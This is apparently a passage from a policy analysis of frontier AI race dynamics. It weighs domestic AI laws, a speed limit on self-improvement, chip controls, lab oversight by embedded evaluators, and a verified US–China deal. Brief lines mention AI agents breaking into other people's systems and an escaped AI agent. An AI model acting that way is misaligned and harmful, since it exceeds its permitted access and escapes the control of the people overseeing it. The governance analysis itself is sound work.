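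The gap between labs' and governments' takeoff expectations blocks this intervention where labs need government help. An official who doubts a fast takeoff would refuse any demanding request but might still send a letter, which takes almost no effort. If rivalry with Beijing drove the race, Washington would have a reason to refuse even the letter.

### Five principles for a law

A law binds every lab in the country and raises no antitrust problem. In November Amodei proposed five elements for such a law, and Lifland quotes the proposal at length.

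1. Risk assessments. A lab would assess each new frontier model when it started training it and again when it started using it internally, and would publish serious incidents.
2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies, or organisations that they license, would test the models.
3. Embedded evaluators. Outsiders with roughly the access of an employee would check whether a lab's precautions are adequate and work as described.
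4. A speed limit. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a lab could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait.
5. Pacing the frontier, so that safety work can keep up with capabilities.

Amodei also wants the government to be able to block releases, and even training and internal use, if the risk to the public is unacceptable. A set procedure would guard against arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports the power but doubts that any procedure can avoid contested judgement calls, because the science of measuring these risks is too immature.

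Embedded evaluators matter most in a race between labs, where each suspects the others of cheating. A lab that claims to be waiting 90 days could be using its new model for research the whole time. Outsiders wouldn't know, but an evaluator with access to the lab's offices and systems might. Anthropic has begun working with some embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Evaluators need a regulator who will act on their findings. Federal Reserve supervisors had identified serious problems at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023, but they didn't make the bank fix them in time.

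OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, published in June, would not let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, block a model's release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), an Institute for Security and Technology paper that marks up the blueprint, notes that every model would have to go through a CAISI evaluation before release, but the lab could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Labs could therefore release models without an evaluation if CAISI were too understaffed to finish on time. The paper suggests that with only about five frontier labs, government testers might be faster and more independent than the private industry of assessors that OpenAI wants to create.

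The speed limit is the only one of the first four principles that acts directly on recursive self-improvement. The pre-release review in Trump's June order delays sales but lets a lab use its new model for research at once. Amodei's waiting period lets customers use the model but requires the lab to build the next one with older tools for two or three months. Since each model helps to make its successor, a wait at every step adds up. Lifland's group estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait, starting in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day experiment, if the company kept it up, would delay the second milestone by about four weeks. These estimates are medians of very wide ranges.

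A delay of 3.5 to 5 months would use up 29% to 83% of a lead of 6 to 12 months, and more than the whole lead if the Asia Society's lower estimate of two or three months is right.

Lifland and Amodei disagree about how to pace AI development. Amodei sees more promise in stopping models that reach dangerous capabilities without matching improvements in safety. Lifland would cap the compute labs use for AI research. A cap is cruder, but a regulator can count chips more easily than it can judge whether a model is safe enough.

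The belief gap affects some of the five principles more than others. An official who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy can still support risk assessments, audits and evaluators, because AI agents have already broken into other people's systems. But a speed limit on self-improvement makes sense only to someone who thinks self-improvement might accelerate out of control. A Congress of sceptics would therefore be most likely to pass the parts of the law that slow the labs least.

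Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks they could push an AI bill through. But Trump can veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber. Meanwhile, states can legislate and injured people can sue, and Amodei wants to protect both routes. He would let states go further than federal law in most areas, and he would not let a company escape liability by showing that it followed the rules. Liability doesn't depend on officials' views about takeoff, but lawsuits come too late for the worst accidents.

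If states drove the race, a government might still want to know what its labs were building and whether their models were hacking its agencies. But it would be much less willing to keep a speed limit once the rival state got close.

### Does slowing the leader hand China the race?

The main objection to all of these domestic measures is that Chinese labs would carry on. ChinaTechNews' *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (September 2026) summarises an unnamed analyst's argument that slowing US labs would also slow Chinese labs, which depend on distilling US models because they are short of compute. Helen Toner of CSET made a related argument in Foreign Affairs in 2023, writing that Chinese language models relied heavily on American research.

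The image describes the mechanism correctly but oversimplifies, because Chinese labs also make progress of their own. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish homegrown capabilities, which come from domestic chips, talent and data, from those that come from the United States through smuggled compute, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models as assistants. They argue that the size of today's gap matters less than what would happen to it if American labs slowed down.

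A simple model gives a rough estimate of how much the American lead would shrink if American labs slowed down. Suppose both countries now advance at the same speed, and a share s of Chinese progress depends on the American frontier moving. If American labs drop to half speed, Chinese labs drop to 1 − s/2 of their current speed. Over a year, American labs make six months' worth of progress and Chinese labs make 12 − 6s months' worth, so the lead shrinks by 6 − 6s months.

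| Share of Chinese progress that depends on the US frontier | Lead lost after one year at half speed | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 12 months |
| Half | 3 months | 6 months |
| 90% | 0.6 months | 1.2 months |

If American labs slowed down, Chinese labs would gain on them unless s, the share of Chinese progress that depends on American progress, were 100%. Nobody has a good estimate of s, because the importance of distillation is disputed. Smuggled chips shouldn't count towards it, since they work just as well when American labs slow down. A slowdown's effect on Chinese labs would also be delayed, because they could go on learning from models already on sale. And s would fall as the gap closed, since Chinese labs would have less left to copy. An American slowdown would therefore lose less of the lead if Chinese labs are following American ones, but a long enough slowdown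 would still lose all of it.

The objection that regulation could erode the US lead over China is weakest against modest rules. *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that only rules that slow the development of powerful systems raise this concern, and that incident reporting, for example, does not. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules would affect the race so little that "even the sign is uncertain". That may be true of audits, but a two-year slowdown would have a larger and clearer effect.

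China's experience is mildly encouraging for regulating labs. Its 2023 rules required chatbots to answer at least 90% of test questions acceptably, and some companies waited months for approval, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Others gave up on generative AI. The gap with American models then narrowed. But the rules delayed the release of models rather than their training, and China was catching up by methods that a leader can't use.

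### What the chip lead could pay for

Chip controls restrict Nvidia, cloud companies and Chinese labs, but they don't slow any American lab. In a race driven by labs, their main use is to let the US slow its own labs with less risk that Chinese labs catch up.

Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times China's AI compute, and that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Research speed doesn't rise in proportion to compute, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. He estimates that 3.5 times the compute gives about 1.9 times the speed at equal capability, roughly what a square-root rule would give. Under that rule, a lab could trade speed for safety as follows.

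| Share of its compute the American lab spends on research | Research speed compared with the Chinese lab | Share left for safety, security and customers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.9 times | None |
| 57% | 1.4 times | 43% |
| 29% | Equal | 71% |

So an American lab might give up most of its research compute and still keep pace. Chip controls also matter to it in this calculation. If the Chinese lab doubled its compute, the American lab's top speed would fall from 1.9 to 1.3 times the Chinese lab's, and the American lab would need 57% of its compute to stay level.

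Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute. If three equal Chinese labs worked as one, the American advantage would shrink to about 1.08. The race would then be state-driven, and most of the room for a slowdown would disappear.

Another reason for caution is that most estimates show the American lead shrinking, when it should be growing if American labs really did research 1.9 times as fast. Parrack would presumably reply that compute matters more as AI does more of the research. Copying may also have hidden the advantage. Parrack warns that the lead is "functionally illusory" if China can steal a model's weights or distil it overnight, and he sees pacing as a chance to improve security. Tilmanr and Schaeffer also single out distillation, because it may matter a great deal and is relatively easy to fix.

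The belief gap is less of a problem for chip controls, because officials can want them for military reasons without expecting a fast takeoff. Amodei supports the three export-control measures before Congress. A bill that combined those measures with a speed limit would offer something to people worried about either China or AI, though companies that sell chips would still oppose the export controls.

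### Whether a domestic slowdown is enough

Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". He mentions cooperation with China as the last step of his plan, but his proposed law deals with American companies. Lifland thinks Amodei is implying that a domestic slowdown would probably be enough, and disagrees. His group expects that making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years. The American lead is much shorter than that, so a deal with China is probably necessary.

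Parrack's numbers help show how much time a domestic slowdown could add. Suppose an American lab is 12 months of full-speed research away from AI that it can't yet control. If it slowed to the Chinese lab's speed, the same research would take about 22 months, so it would gain ten months without losing any of its lead. If it also used up a lead of 6 to 12 months, it would gain 16 to 22 months in all. That is about the "extra year or two" that Amodei wants but far short of many years, and it leaves no lead and no margin for error in the estimates.

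The extra compute would allow more safety research in that time, but it can't delay the Chinese lab's arrival, and the date of that arrival limits every domestic plan.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about how hard the safety problem is. Lifland doesn't believe anyone is a year or two from knowing with confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI helping. Amodei is more hopeful, and his company's strategy depends on his being right. A law and tight chip controls might be enough if he is, and would still delay things while governments negotiated if he isn't.

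The AI Futures Project's order of events is almost the reverse of Amodei's. It wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then push hard for an international slowdown. The deal could follow Plan A, the open, jointly monitored slowdown described in *AI 2040*, or Plan S, an agreement to prevent superintelligence until people know how to build it safely. The United States would fall back on Plan B only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race. It would then go as slowly as it could without losing and slow China by other means. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. In a race driven by labs, the group's plan also has a practical problem at the first step, because the government would have to stop labs that it has so far declined even to regulate.

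### A deal with Beijing

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists. In September, when Trump hosted Xi, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline can stop one side from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't affect the speed of research.

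MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want to keep the dialogue modest. Under "parallel" action, an idea they borrow from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, each government would explain how it tests models and what it has learned, then adopt whatever precautions it thought sensible, whether or not the other did the same. Export controls would stay off the agenda. They blame the failure of the 2024 Geneva meeting partly on Washington sending technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, who turned the talk to trade. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wants more from the dialogue, including some limits on China's development of AI and modest ones on America's.

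Parallel action suits governments that don't expect a fast takeoff, because they can agree about hackers and biological weapons without agreeing about superintelligence. It can't support a long slowdown, because each side would slow down only as much as suited it anyway, which in a lab-driven race is hardly at all.

A deal on the pace of AI development would need terms that China could accept. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue that Beijing will not sign a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual one. Washington could therefore also use chip controls for bargaining. But the labs want the controls to keep their lead, and Washington can't both trade them away and rely on them to preserve the US lead during a domestic slowdown.

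The deal would also need verification, which the Fudan analysts say would be difficult for several reasons. Missile silos are visible, but a company can train a model secretly in a private data centre, and outsiders can't see improvements to its algorithms. Labs now update models within weeks or months, so the technology could change several times while diplomats negotiated. Thousands of start-ups and universities also work on AI, and some of the work is moving onto classified military networks, where foreign inspectors will not be welcome.

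A deal could cover only the largest clusters, because a start-up with a few hundred chips can't train a frontier model. Inspectors would need a list of those clusters, which smuggling makes harder to compile in China. They would also need a limit they could measure, so a cap on research compute would suit them better than Amodei's waiting period. Only someone inside a lab could check the waiting period, because it depends on what the lab does with a model internally. To both sides, letting in evaluators chosen by the rival government would look like inviting spies, so each government might have to supervise its own labs and share the results, with neutral experts to settle disputes.

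If labs set the pace, a treaty would depend on domestic law, because it wouldn't bind OpenAI or Anthropic until Congress or a regulator acted. China already has a registration system to build on, though it covers services offered to the public and not research. Evaluators embedded in the labs would be useful even before a deal, because without them the United States couldn't show that its own labs were complying.

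### The levers under each diagnosis

The table sets each lever against the two diagnoses, with protection against theft and distillation as a lever of its own.

| Lever | If labs set the pace | If states set the pace | Helps under both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lab slows alone | Delays that lab by weeks and may set an example | Almost nothing, since the state can turn to another lab | No |
| Agreement among labs | Removes the main reason to hurry | Little, because a racing government would block it | No |
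| Risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators | Show each lab whether its rivals follow the rules | Tell a government what its labs are doing and give a treaty something to check | Yes |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Slows all American labs together, by months | Unlikely to last once China gets close | Only if China accepts one too |
| Chip controls | Nothing alone, but they make room for a domestic limit | Slow the rival, and may make Beijing hurry | Only with a limit at home |
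| Protection against theft and distillation | Makes a slowdown cost less of the lead | Protects the lead | Yes |
| US–China dialogue and hotline | Help to contain accidents | Make it less likely that an accident looks like an attack | Yes, but not by slowing the race |
| Verified limits in both countries | Answer the China argument against domestic limits | Slow both sides | Yes |
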